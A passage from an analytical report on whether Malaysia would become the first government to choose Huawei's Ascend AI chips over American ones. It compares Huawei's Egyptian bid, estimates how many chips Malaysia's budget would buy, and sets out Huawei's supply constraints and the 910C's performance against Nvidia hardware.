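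Malaysia could reduce the risk by letting only TM's staff administer the system, keeping control of the encryption keys and logging every visit by a Huawei engineer. Safeguards like these, which theCUBE Research recommends for any supplier, would protect less against a hidden flaw in Huawei's own software, which TM's engineers might not be able to find. Malaysia may decide to accept that risk for ordinary government records, but it is harder to accept for military and intelligence files, which Bloomberg says the project would also hold.

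### Do American controls create Huawei's market?

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called American export controls a "failure" that had cost US companies billions of dollars in sales, Lim reported. Huang mainly argues that when American companies can't sell in China, Chinese companies have more reason to develop their own chips and chipmaking machines. He had a financial interest in the issue, because Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion in a single quarter from new limits on one chip. But the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had also concluded that the United States couldn't expect to lead by more than a year or two, however aggressive its controls.

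The argument for other countries is that buyers turn to Huawei when the US limits their access to American chips. According to Domino Theory, the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule would have capped countries such as Malaysia at the equivalent of 49,901 Nvidia H100s each through 2027, with some flexibility for small orders. The Oracle cluster alone has room for more than twice that many GPUs. Domino Theory agreed with Sacks that the Trump administration was right to scrap the rule, because American companies had to be free to compete.

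American restrictions on AI models may have a similar effect. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, noted that the administration was promoting American AI abroad when it told Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two new models. He warned that other countries were already frustrated with American technology and wanted more control over their own.

American officials who defend the controls can point to Malaysia's retreat in May 2025. They can also reply that, while the limits on Nvidia's sales may increase demand for Ascend chips, the limits on chipmaking equipment reduce the number Huawei can make. SemiAnalysis found that the controls had hampered SMIC, and that Huawei made up the difference with dies it shouldn't have been able to get. On that evidence, better enforcement would have left Huawei with much less to sell abroad. The 2022 controls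 also didn't start Huawei's effort, since the first Ascend chips came out in 2018.

Huang's argument doesn't explain Malaysia's reported preference very well. In September 2026 TM was already using Nvidia chips, and the government was discussing a tender in which Nvidia could compete. Anwar complains about the CLOUD Act, an American law that isn't an export control. The argument became more relevant in November, when a report said Nvidia had halted server shipments to Malaysia. If Malaysia orders from Huawei because Nvidia can't deliver, American controls will deserve much of the blame.

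### Where the views part

Several of these positions are compatible. Malaysia could place a small order for defensible reasons, and Huawei could still gain a valuable reference customer. How much that customer would be worth to Huawei depends on five things that people dispute or don't know.

The precedent would be less valuable to Huawei if another government had already chosen Ascend chips over American ones. Its value also depends on how many chips Malaysia wants and whether Huawei can spare them, because failing to deliver an order would be worse for Huawei than not getting one. The 910C would also have to perform well enough for TM to recommend it. American pressure could stop the purchase or have consequences serious enough to deter other governments, while a mild response would encourage them. Finally, other governments would have to want what Malaysia bought, and some may have no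 use for a national AI cloud or may already have good access to Nvidia chips.

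## Whether Malaysia would be the first

In the May 2025 speech that her office withdrew, Teo Nie Ching said that Malaysia would be the first country to activate Ascend servers "at national scale", Free Malaysia Today reported. Zuhair headlined an article *Malaysia Becomes the First Nation Outside China to Deploy Huawei’s Ascend Chips*, but acknowledged in it that the government hadn't explicitly said so. Nobody has since reported an Ascend installation of that size in Malaysia.

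Bloomberg made a more careful claim in September 2026. Its value to Huawei depends on exactly what Malaysia would be the first to do and on whether Egypt does it sooner.

### What Bloomberg's claim covers

Deccan Chronicle printed the claim that Malaysia would be the first foreign government known to be "officially opting for Chinese AI accelerators over American ones". Because opting only requires a decision, Malaysia would meet that description as soon as it announced an award, before signing a contract or receiving any chips. Huawei would get its publicity then, but a country that ordered later could still have a working system sooner.

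Under this wording, the buyer has to be a government, but TM might sign the order itself. If TM's engineers chose the chip for their own reasons, it would be hard to say that Malaysia had "officially" adopted it. A public decision by MCMC or the cabinet would make the adoption official. Skyvast's eight chips don't count because the project was private.

Bloomberg's wording sets no minimum deployment size, but a trial of a few Ascend servers alongside a larger Nvidia system would hardly count as choosing Chinese chips over American ones.

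It is harder to tell whether Malaysia would be the first if rented access counts. Another government could already have used Ascend chips through Huawei's cloud without announcing it, since Huawei was offering foreign customers remote access to a 384-chip system in China as early as 2025. But that would have little in common with Malaysia's plan for a system in its own country.

The hardest condition to meet is "over American ones", because the buyer must have an American alternative. The United States has barred sales of advanced chips to Russia since 2022, so a Russian ministry that bought Ascend chips would not be choosing them over American ones. Malaysia had an alternative in September 2026. If it now ordered from Huawei because Nvidia has reportedly halted shipments, it would no longer be making the choice that Bloomberg described, and the order would be less useful to Huawei's salespeople.

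### The offers of 2025

Huawei's earlier attempts to sell Ascend chips abroad went badly. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that the company had approached potential buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. According to The Exchange Asia's account of the report, *Huawei Pursues AI Chip Exports to Middle East and Asia*, Huawei was offering low thousands of the 910B, which was by then a generation old. It was keeping the newer 910C for Chinese customers who couldn't get the best American chips, and foreign customers could use that chip only remotely.

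None of the approaches had produced a firm deal by then. In the Emirates, Abu Dhabi's state-founded Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence had reportedly shown no interest. The Saudi talks had gone further and involved the Saudi Data & AI Authority, a government agency, although its spokesperson said the matter was outside its scope. Bajwa (2025) described the status of the Thai talks as unclear in *Huawei Seeks Global Markets for Its AI Chips As Alternative to Nvidia's*, a Reuters summary of the same report. The Exchange Asia adds that negotiations over about 3,000 chips for Malaysia also appeared unresolved. The Malaysian government had distanced itself from the plan two months earlier, so the plan may still have been under discussion after the retraction.

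A small supply of an older chip was never a very attractive offer, and the Gulf states were waiting for a better one. They had announced multi-billion-dollar AI deals with American companies during President Trump's visit in May 2025 and needed US licences for the chips. A state-backed Saudi AI fund had already said it would divest from Chinese technology if Washington asked. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised chip sales to two state-backed companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia. *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) contrasts these sales with China's smaller deals in the region. Once the sales were authorised, neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia had much reason to take a few thousand 910Bs.

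The failure came even though Gulf buyers already knew Chinese suppliers. Lee cites a count of dozens of agreements involving Chinese technology companies in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates since 2018, including a 2020 deal for Huawei to develop AI that reads and processes Arabic. Much of this work was in surveillance and smart cities, and the largest contract with a published value was a $206 million joint venture. Gulf governments were willing to buy Chinese software and cameras but wanted American chips for their largest AI projects.

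### Huawei's bid in Egypt

Egypt is the only other country whose government is known to have considered a detailed Ascend offer in 2026. Huawei had been promoting the idea there for months. In April it held an AI data-centre summit in Egypt and released a reference design for such centres in North Africa, according to Arab Finance's *Huawei unveils North Africa AI strategy at AI Data Center Innovation Summit* (2026), based on a press release.

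On 26 August Bloomberg reported that Huawei had bid on an Egyptian government tender. Its reporters had seen bid documents, so the details are firmer than anything known about Malaysia. According to The Next Web's *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling*, Huawei proposed 2,008 Ascend chips. Of these, 1,408 would come from the 950 series and form a cloud for training AI models. The other 600, either from the 950 series or the older 910B, would run finished models in two inference clusters. Huawei planned to build everything in 12 months.

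Huawei's offer to Egypt was better than its 2025 offers, when it would export only its second-best chip, because it proposed the newer 950DT. But the option of using 910Bs for inference would let Huawei fill almost a third of the order with old stock.

The machines would serve the military, surveillance and other parts of government, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, which published Bloomberg's report in Arabic. Huawei bid with iFlytek, a Chinese maker of speech-recognition and surveillance technology. Both companies have been on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist, since 2019. They offered software to recognise vehicles and people by checking them against a national population database, and what their documents called a "one screen panoramic view of the city".

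One slide in the 102-page presentation included the insignia of China's Ministry of Public Security among its examples of "basic video applications". This suggests that the companies were selling Egypt a system modelled on Chinese policing. It doesn't show that the ministry took part in the bid, since the companies may have reused pictures from work in China.

The surveillance software complicates any comparison with Malaysia, where no one has reported a similar package. If Egypt chose Huawei, it might do so more for the software, or for a supplier that asked few questions about its use, than for the chips. Bloomberg couldn't establish which applications an American bid would include, or whether Washington would forbid some of them.

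### The American counter-bid

When the Trump administration learned of Huawei's bid for an AI data center in Egypt, the State Department contacted Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about forming a consortium to bid against it. Channel Insider's *Huawei Bids for Egypt AI Data Center as US Weighs Counteroffer* (2026) reported on 27 August that none of the three had confirmed it would take part. On 31 August, Alhurra, an American-funded Arabic news outlet, reported that Egypt hadn't disclosed what Huawei's offer was worth, whether it had received an American proposal or when it would decide.

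According to The Next Web, the administration's programme to promote AI exports to developing countries had run for over a year without producing a deal, and the State Department wouldn't say whether federal money was available for Egypt. American AI companies hadn't treated Egypt as much of a market. AI chip shipments to Egypt have needed American permission since 2023, which gave Washington some power over the terms but also handicaps American bidders, who need a licence that Huawei doesn't.

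President Xi Jinping arrived in Cairo on 1 September, his first visit in a decade. He and President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi agreed to "expand cooperation" on AI and technology but signed no concrete agreements, as AFP reported in The Peninsula's *Egypt moves to build $1 bn AI data centre with Nvidia tech* (2026). The day after Xi left, Egypt's communications minister met an American consortium of data-centre developers. It appears to be the group in Telecompaper's *Egypt meets Heka Data and US consortium over integrated data centre*, which says Heka Data's chairman led the delegation. Neither account of the meeting mentions Nvidia, AMD or Microsoft.

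Then, on 9 September, the minister announced Egypt's first large-scale AI data centre, which would use Nvidia technology. Its backers aim for 200 megawatts at a cost of $1 billion, but the first phase is a 20-megawatt facility worth $200 million, spread over three years. Williams (2026), in *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre*, sets out who does what:

- Vodafone Business will provide cloud services and bring in corporate customers.
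- Cassava Technologies, Nvidia's main partner in Africa, will operate the centre and rent out the GPUs.
- Elsewedy Electric, an Egyptian company, will handle construction and power.

Lee's reading of this deal as a victory for Washington over Beijing goes further than the evidence. Three private companies are building the centre, and none is among those the State Department approached. A $1 billion venture between three partners also takes longer to negotiate than the two weeks between Bloomberg's report and the signing, so the talks probably began before most people had heard of Huawei's bid. The announcement included no statement that the government had rejected Huawei or closed its tender.

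The Nvidia centre could still hurt Huawei's chances, because once it is running, ministries could rent computing there instead of buying 2,008 Ascend chips. Egypt has also continued to deal with American companies. *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that in late September Egypt's communications ministry was preparing a memorandum with Nvidia on computing, skills and start-ups. *US firms partner on $750mn AI data centre in Egypt's New Capital* (XOL Africa, 2026) reported that in November an American technology company, Aedan Looking Glass, joined the Saudi-backed developer Magnom Properties in a plan for another AI data centre in Egypt's new capital.

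These are mostly commercial projects, while Huawei offered a system for the state's own use, including by its army. A government might want both, especially if it expected Washington to attach conditions to military or surveillance use of American chips. Egypt doesn't appear to have announced an award by early December 2026, so Huawei may still win the tender.

### Brazil and Huawei's unnamed customers

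Bloomberg's claim about Malaysia covers all Chinese AI chips, not just Huawei's, so a government could disprove it without buying any Ascend chips. Brazil might already have done so. The Next Web reports that Brazil is building two AI supercomputers, one Chinese and one American, but doesn't identify the buyer or the chips. If the Brazilian state ordered a machine with Chinese accelerators, it officially chose Chinese chips before Malaysia did, although it chose them alongside American ones, which isn't quite what Bloomberg meant. Huawei itself seems to be at an earlier stage in Latin America. The head of its cloud business there told the South China Morning Post that it was studying whether to sell its newest chips in the region.

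Malaysia could end up like Brazil, with Huawei chips in the national AI project and Nvidia chips in TM's commercial service. Bloomberg's claim would then be true of the project but not of the country's AI computing as a whole.

The claim that nobody outside China has bought Ascend chips looks weaker. In August Bloomberg described a sale to Egypt as potentially the first known Ascend export, after more than a year of trying. But a month later Xu said that small quantities were going abroad. If he was right, some Ascend chips are already in use overseas, by customers he didn't name. He had some reason to exaggerate foreign interest, but he said this while explaining why Huawei wasn't selling more abroad, which makes it more believable. The customers might be private companies, and the chips might be on loan rather than sold.

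Other outlets reworded Bloomberg's claim about Egypt in ways that change its meaning. Channel Insider's version, the first "publicly confirmed" export, is compatible with what Xu said. So is the "first major export deal" in Business Today Egypt's *Huawei pitches Egypt on AI data center with advanced chips* (2026), since small trial shipments wouldn't count as major. Adeli (2026), in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*, limits the claim to Huawei's most advanced Ascend processors, so an order for 910Cs wouldn't make Malaysia the first under that wording.

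The offers and plans that have become public are few enough to list:

| Country | Buyer or prospect | Chip | Number | Latest known status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence | 910B | Low thousands offered | No interest, July 2025 | The Exchange Asia |
| Saudi Arabia | Several bodies, including the Saudi Data & AI Authority | 910B | Low thousands offered | Advanced talks in July 2025, no known sale | The Exchange Asia |
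| Thailand | Not named | 910B | Low thousands offered | Unclear, July 2025 | Bajwa |
| Malaysia (2025) | Skyvast, a private company | Ascend, model not given | 3,000 "units" planned | Ministry withdrew the announcement | Free Malaysia Today |
| Egypt | Government | 950 series, possibly some 910B | 2,008 | Bid submitted, no known award | The Next Web |
| Malaysia (2026) | Government, with TM as operator | 910C | Not known | Under evaluation | Deccan Chronicle |
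| Not named | Not named | Ascend, model not given | Small quantities | Tests and some supply, September 2026 | Xu |

### Could Egypt get there first?

On this record, Malaysia would probably not be the first foreign place to use Ascend chips, but it could still be the first government to publicly choose them over American ones it could have had. Bloomberg reported the second claim, which is also the one Huawei most needs, because it can't publicly cite an unnamed customer.

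Egypt could be first if it decides sooner. Huawei had a detailed bid in Egypt's tender in August, while Malaysia was still discussing in September whether to hold a second tender. But Egypt has since welcomed several American-linked projects, and its government may have lost interest in Huawei's offer or be using it to get better terms from Washington. MEA Tech Watch's *Huawei bids to supply Egypt with 2,008 AI chips* points out that an American rival would strengthen Egypt's negotiating position. Neither country has published a date for its decision.

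An Egyptian award might also fit the words "over American ones" better. Bloomberg thought the tender could be the first in which the United States and China competed directly for the same government AI data centre. If an American consortium bid and lost, Egypt would have chosen Huawei over a competing American offer. If the consortium never formed, Egypt would have chosen the only detailed offer it had, and a Malaysian tender in which Nvidia competed and lost would be stronger evidence of a preference for Huawei.

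Egypt might be the first government to choose Ascend chips, but Malaysia could be the first to run them on any scale. Even if Egypt had signed in December 2026, Huawei's 12-month plan would have put completion at the end of 2027. TM already runs data centres in Malaysia, and the 910C is an established product, so a first batch there could be working within months of an order if Huawei had chips to spare.

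If Egypt signed a contract first, a Malaysian order would be less novel but still useful to Huawei. Even then, Malaysia would be the first government known to choose Huawei without the surveillance package, and the first known to do so where American companies had invested heavily in data centres.

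## How big the order could be and whether Huawei could fill it

Half of Malaysia's 2 billion ringgit would buy about 11,500 Ascend 910Cs at the reported price of Huawei's 384-chip system. That is less than 1 per cent of the AI chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. But Huawei may be running out of the foreign parts that go into the 910C, and Chinese companies have bought up much of the stock. The timing of Malaysia's order could therefore matter more than its size.

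### What the budget would buy

Nobody has published a chip count, so an estimate has to start from the price. Wccftech reports a claimed price of $8 million for one CloudMatrix 384, or about $20,800 per chip, including the servers and network links. *China's AI Chip Price Surge* (2026), from the newsletter AsiaAI.FYI, lists a single 910C card at 110,000 yuan, or about $16,400.

The system price is the better guide because Malaysia would need complete machines. The card price is also hard to date. The newsletter labels it an old price from January, but gives the same label to a price of 80,000 yuan for the 950PR. Reuters' sources said the 950PR cost about 60,000 yuan in January and had passed 80,000 by September, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) ("Huawei doesn't have enough AI chips to sell").

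At $8 million per system, and counting only whole systems, three possible shares of the budget would buy the following:

| Share spent on Huawei systems | Amount | 384-chip systems | Ascend 910Cs | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 500 million ringgit ($124 million) | 15 | 5,760 | 8 megawatts |
| 50% | 1 billion ringgit ($247 million) | 30 | 11,520 | 17 megawatts |
| 75% | 1.5 billion ringgit ($371 million) | 46 | 17,664 | 26 megawatts |

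The power figures assume each system draws 560 kilowatts, as heise's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* reports, and exclude the power needed to cool the building. Thirty systems would need almost as much power as the 20-megawatt first phase of Egypt's Nvidia data centre.

The rest of the money would have to cover buildings, cooling, electricity, staff, and the ordinary servers and storage that any government cloud needs. TM already has data centres, which would save on construction, but 75 per cent still looks high for a project that also has to store government records, especially if the 2 billion ringgit must cover several years of running costs. An order of 6,000 to 12,000 chips seems more likely, assuming Malaysia uses Huawei for the whole project. It could also split the work between Huawei and Nvidia and buy far fewer Huawei chips.

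The price could change the number of chips as much as the budget share does. If systems now cost 50 per cent more, half the budget would buy 20 systems, or 7,680 chips. With a 30 per cent discount, it would buy 44 systems, or almost 17,000 chips.

If the 3,000 "units" in the withdrawn May 2025 plan were chips, they would cost about $63 million at the system price, an eighth of the new budget. Even the smallest order in the table would be almost twice as large. If the units were eight-chip servers, they would cost $500 million, almost exactly the new project's whole budget. That match is probably a coincidence, since the budget has to pay for so much else.

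### Small change for both companies

Gordon (2024) reported that Huawei expected almost $100 billion in sales for 2023, so the entire Malaysian budget would equal only about half a per cent of its annual revenue. The order would be a larger share of its AI chip revenue, which Huawei expects to be about $12 billion in 2026, according to AI Directory, relaying the Financial Times. Thirty systems would add $240 million, or 2 per cent of that figure.

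The $12 billion is Huawei's own forecast, but it seems plausible. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 750,000 of the 950PR and 430,000 of the 910C in 2026. At the January price for the 950PR and the newsletter's price for the 910C, those chips would bring in just under $14 billion. Morgan Stanley estimates that all Chinese suppliers together will sell about $21 billion of AI chips in China this year, according to Tom's Hardware.

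Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in a single quarter, Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). At that rate, Nvidia brings in as much as the whole Malaysian budget in just over nine hours. Neither Nvidia nor Huawei has much reason to compete hard for the order on revenue alone.

### Dies, yield and the factories

Each 910C needs two working logic dies, so the 2.9 million TSMC dies that SemiAnalysis counted would be enough for 1.45 million chips if Huawei used them for nothing else. SMIC can also make the dies, but presumably only in comparatively small quantities, according to heise.

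In 2025 a former Trump administration official said Huawei could make only about 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI's estimate for the year is four times as high. As The Exchange Asia notes, the official's figure excluded the stockpiled TSMC dies, which helps explain why it was so low.

When those dies run out, Huawei will depend on SMIC, which has had problems with yield, the share of dies that work. According to a commentary on 凤凰网, the 910C's yield was 40 per cent in early 2025 and still limits output. Defects are spread fairly evenly over a silicon wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, the yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit area and A is the die's area.

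Epoch AI puts each 910C die at about 665 square millimetres and each 950 die at about 400, and thinks Huawei probably made the newer dies smaller to improve the yield. If 40 per cent of the large dies work, the model predicts that about 58 per cent of the small ones will. A standard 300-millimetre wafer fits roughly 80 large dies or 140 small ones, and each chip uses two dies, so one wafer would produce about 16 of the 910C or 41 of the 950. The true numbers will differ because SMIC makes the 950 with a newer process, but Huawei has little reason to spend scarce wafers on new 910Cs for Malaysia.

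Huawei also needs the same factories to make chips for its phones. In September 2026, a reporter asked Richard Yu, the Huawei executive best known for running its phone business, how the company divides its supply of advanced chips. Yu said that Chinese capacity couldn't keep up with demand and that Ascend also needed that capacity, but that Huawei could broadly meet its planned phone shipments, 虎嗅网 reports.

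TSMC suspended some advanced orders from other Chinese chip designers after the latest American curbs, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. If those designers turn to SMIC, which has had trouble expanding, Huawei could soon face more competition for wafers.

### The memory shortage

The most detailed forecast for 2026 is Epoch AI's, which works out how many chips Huawei can make from the memory it can get. Its median of 1.5 million breaks down as follows:

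| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated units, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Old stock of Samsung HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The total matches what Huawei expects to ship, as reported by the Wall Street Journal, and the commentary on 凤凰网 puts the company's target at 1.5 million to 2 million. Epoch AI is less sure of the mix than of the total. It estimates that Huawei's chips will supply less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, or 6 per cent at the top of its range.

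The figure for the 950DT may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Xu's timetable also leaves almost no time for large-scale supply in 2026. According to AsiaAI.FYI, Chinese chip companies increasingly buy HBM on grey markets at several times the price international buyers pay.

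The shortage seems likely to last well into 2027. *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in early December Huawei asked prospective customers for its next chip, the 960DT, to supply their own HBM. Huawei now expects to have that chip ready in the first quarter of 2027, instead of late 2027 as on its previous roadmap. Its researchers are due to present a custom HBM design at a conference in February, but the paper won't by itself increase Huawei's memory supply.

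Most of the Samsung memory is an older type that doesn't fit the 950DT, Huawei's best chip, so using it in 910Cs doesn't reduce how many 950DTs Huawei can make. But once that stock runs out, Huawei would have to find new memory to make more 910Cs.

Customers had already claimed many of the chips before Bloomberg's story about Malaysia. Liang (2026) reported the shortage ten days earlier, on 28 August, in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*. Huawei delivered 150,000 of the chips in the first quarter of 2026, according to the commentary on 凤凰网. If Epoch AI's figure for the year is right, that left about 280,000 for the other nine months. The commentary also cites industry estimates that Huawei can make only several thousand a month. Those estimates fit the quarterly figure only if most of the deliveries came from stock. At 5,000 a month, an order for 11,520 chips would take more than two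 months of production.

Malaysia might therefore need chips that Huawei had set aside or another customer gave up. Huawei could offer the 950PR instead, since it makes more of those chips and they don't depend on HBM. But the 950PR reads memory only half as fast as the 910C, a serious drawback for a system that mainly answers users' questions.

### The queue in China

According to the commentary on 凤凰网, purchasing managers at leading Chinese AI companies were calling in favours and offering to pay in advance for a few thousand extra 910Cs in mid-August 2026. ByteDance and Alibaba had bought up the existing stock, while Tencent, Baidu and iFlytek were waiting for their chips. Resellers sometimes charged more than 30 per cent above the normal price. The commentary gives no source for these details, but Liang's report and Xu's remarks support its account of a shortage. When asked about supply,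 Xu urged Huawei's manufacturing partners to go faster and produce more, according to 虎嗅网.

Demand for the newer chips is greater still. DeepSeek's planned order for 160,000 950DTs is about 14 times as large as a Malaysian order for 11,520 910Cs. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek's order is worth $2.56 billion, or $16,000 per chip. But China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card in September, 20 to 50 per cent more than two months earlier. At that price, DeepSeek's order would cost almost $6 billion. DeepSeek may have negotiated a large discount, or the $2.56 billion estimate may be based on an older price. Published prices are therefore a poor guide to what Malaysia would pay.

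Huawei is also deploying and testing a single cluster with 256,000 computing cards, according to its own summary of Xu's September press session (*Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era*, LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). That is more than 20 times the number of chips in Malaysia's 30 systems.

The queue for Huawei's chips may soon get longer. On 2 December Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips, because new American curbs threatened their access to Nvidia hardware in overseas data centres. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and was considering moving as much as half of that, according to AsiaOne's version of the report. Half of 30 billion yuan is about $2.2 billion, more than four times the budget of Malaysia's project.

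Huawei won't get all of that money. Tencent may send more business to Enflame, a chipmaker it backs, while Alibaba and ByteDance plan to spend more on their own chips. Reuters' sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, so the new demand for domestic chips may be smaller than the shifted budgets suggest. But Huawei should remain Tencent's largest domestic supplier in 2027, one of them said, and domestic factories already can't meet demand.

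### What Huawei would give up

If Malaysia paid the same price as Chinese customers, Huawei would lose no revenue by sending chips there. A 30 per cent discount on 30 systems would cost it $72 million, or 0.6 per cent of its expected AI chip revenue for the year. Huawei could afford that for an important foreign customer.

Disappointing Chinese customers is the larger risk, because they can buy from Huawei's rivals. 虎嗅网, citing Reuters, reports that Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Chinese chipmaker, has doubled its shipments to ByteDance this year to 100,000 GPUs and handed over some it had meant to use itself. Once ByteDance's engineers have adapted their programs to another company's chips, Huawei may find it harder to win the business back.

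An order for 11,520 chips, or 30 of Huawei's 384-chip systems, would be 2.7 per cent of the 910Cs in Epoch AI's forecast for 2026, or about ten days of production. Huawei supplied roughly 700 of these systems in the year to September 2026, and at that pace 30 would take little more than two weeks. ByteDance could probably wait that long, but a delay might hurt a smaller company more. Z.AI, a Chinese start-up, has already fallen behind schedule on its next model because of the American curbs, according to AsiaOne. Moonshot AI, another Chinese start-up, has warned that losing overseas computing could lengthen its release cycle from six months to over a year.

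Malaysian customers would also need help from Huawei's engineers, and Huawei may not have many to spare. New customers have to adapt their models and fix software faults, often with the chipmaker's help. In September DeepSeek published software that lets programmers use the same code on Nvidia and Ascend chips. 虎嗅网 expects shared tools like this to let more customers do part of the work themselves. Until then, Huawei would have to staff a team in Kuala Lumpur partly with engineers who would otherwise help customers in China.

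### Why Huawei might send the chips anyway

Xu's statement that Chinese customers come first doesn't rule out a Malaysian order. 凤凰网's *华为徐直军：昇腾950超节点国内都不够用 没计划全面出海* (2026), a report on the same press session, applies his remarks about limited foreign sales only to the 950 systems. Other accounts apply them to Ascend in general, so the reporter may have introduced the distinction. It would fit Huawei's 2025 practice, though, of offering foreign buyers only its older chip. The 910C is now the older chip, so it is the natural one to export.

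The 910C will also become less valuable in China. Chinese companies want it partly because they can't yet get enough 950DTs. If Huawei can supply those in quantity in 2027, a few thousand 910Cs should be easier to spare. But by then Huawei may have stopped making the 910C, and foreign buyers may also want the newer chip. The best time to supply Malaysia may be a short period in 2027 when Chinese customers are moving to the 950DT and Huawei still has 910Cs.

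Beijing has reasons both to restrict and to support the export of Huawei's chips. Every chip sent abroad leaves less computing power for Chinese AI companies, and American curbs are already slowing some of them. But if The Straits Times is right that Beijing backs a campaign to export Chinese AI technology, 11,520 older chips would be little to give up for a government customer that Washington has tried hard to keep. Chinese officials could free up chips for Malaysia by asking a state-linked buyer to wait, though nobody has reported that they have.

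Huawei can also rent computing time to foreign customers while keeping the hardware, through the service covered in TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). If the machines stay in China, Huawei can give the computing time to Chinese customers whenever a foreign contract ends. Malaysia couldn't use such a service for its national AI project without sending its data abroad, so it would ask Huawei for a larger commitment than most foreign customers would.

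That commitment would continue after delivery, because chips fail and TM would need replacements for as long as the system ran, possibly years after Huawei had made its last 910C. A 5 per cent reserve for a 30-system order would take another 576 chips that Huawei could otherwise sell immediately in China. Without a reserve, TM might have to take parts from some machines to repair others, and the governments Huawei hoped to impress would be able to see this.

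## How well the Ascend 910C would do the work

A Malaysian order would help Huawei win other customers only if TM's machines worked well. The 910C is rated a little slower than Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. In Huawei's tests it served a large model at about 90% of the H100's speed, which is probably fast enough for most government work. Software is the bigger worry, because the most detailed account by an outside user describes crashes, missing features and a lot of repair work.

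### The chip beside Nvidia's

Chips calculate faster when they store each number in fewer bits, but the numbers are less precise. Training mostly uses 16 bits, while inference can often use 8 or even 4. The usual unit of speed is the teraflop, a trillion calculations per second.

*Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists 378.9 teraflops at 16 bits for each of the 910C's two logic dies, or about 758 for the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives up to 800. The efficiency figures in Huawei's main paper on the 384-chip system, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), imply that the chip reaches about 1,500 teraflops at 8 bits.

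If Washington allowed the sale, a Malaysian tender could include Nvidia products from the H100, covered in the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), to the GB300, which SemiAnalysis ranks as Nvidia's best current product for inference. Nvidia assumes in most of its advertised GB200 speeds that the chip can skip many zeros, which doubles the speed. The table uses speeds without that assumption.

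| Chip | 16-bit teraflops | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory | Memory speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 758 | 1,500 | Not supported | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | Xue and colleagues; Zuo and colleagues |
| H100 | 990 | 1,980 | Not supported | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*; Zuo and colleagues |
| GB200, per GPU | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 186 GB | 8 TB/s | Nvidia |
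| GB300, per GPU | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 278 GB | 8 TB/s | SemiAnalysis |

The 910C has about three-quarters of the H100's 16-bit speed, nearly the same memory speed and 60 per cent more memory. A GB300 GPU is more than three times as fast as the 910C at 16 bits. If a model still works well at 4 bits, the GB300 can run it at ten times the 910C's best speed.

A 910C installed in 2027 would be slightly worse at arithmetic than a chip Nvidia sold in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, reads memory at 22 terabytes a second, almost seven times as fast as the 910C.

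Waiting for Huawei's newer 950 series would close less of this gap than the name suggests. Xu gave its 8-bit speed as 1,000 teraflops, lower than the 910C's, probably because its logic dies are smaller. But the 950 supports 4-bit arithmetic, at 2,000 teraflops, and has faster links to other chips.

### How linking 384 chips helps

Spreading one model over hundreds of weaker chips works best with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks called experts and use only a few for each token. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion per token. If each die holds one expert, it reads only a small part of the model from memory, and hundreds of dies can read their parts at the same time.

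The dies then have to exchange results constantly, so how well the arrangement works depends on the links between them. Each chip can send 400 gigabytes a second to any other chip in the system, according to Epoch AI. An Nvidia GPU can send 900 gigabytes a second within its group of 72, but only 100 outside it. Huawei therefore has an advantage when a model needs more than 72 chips. Many models that a ministry might use would fit on eight chips, where Huawei has no advantage.

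In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) report that the system has 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. They note that Nvidia designed a similar 256-GPU system in 2022 but dropped it because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

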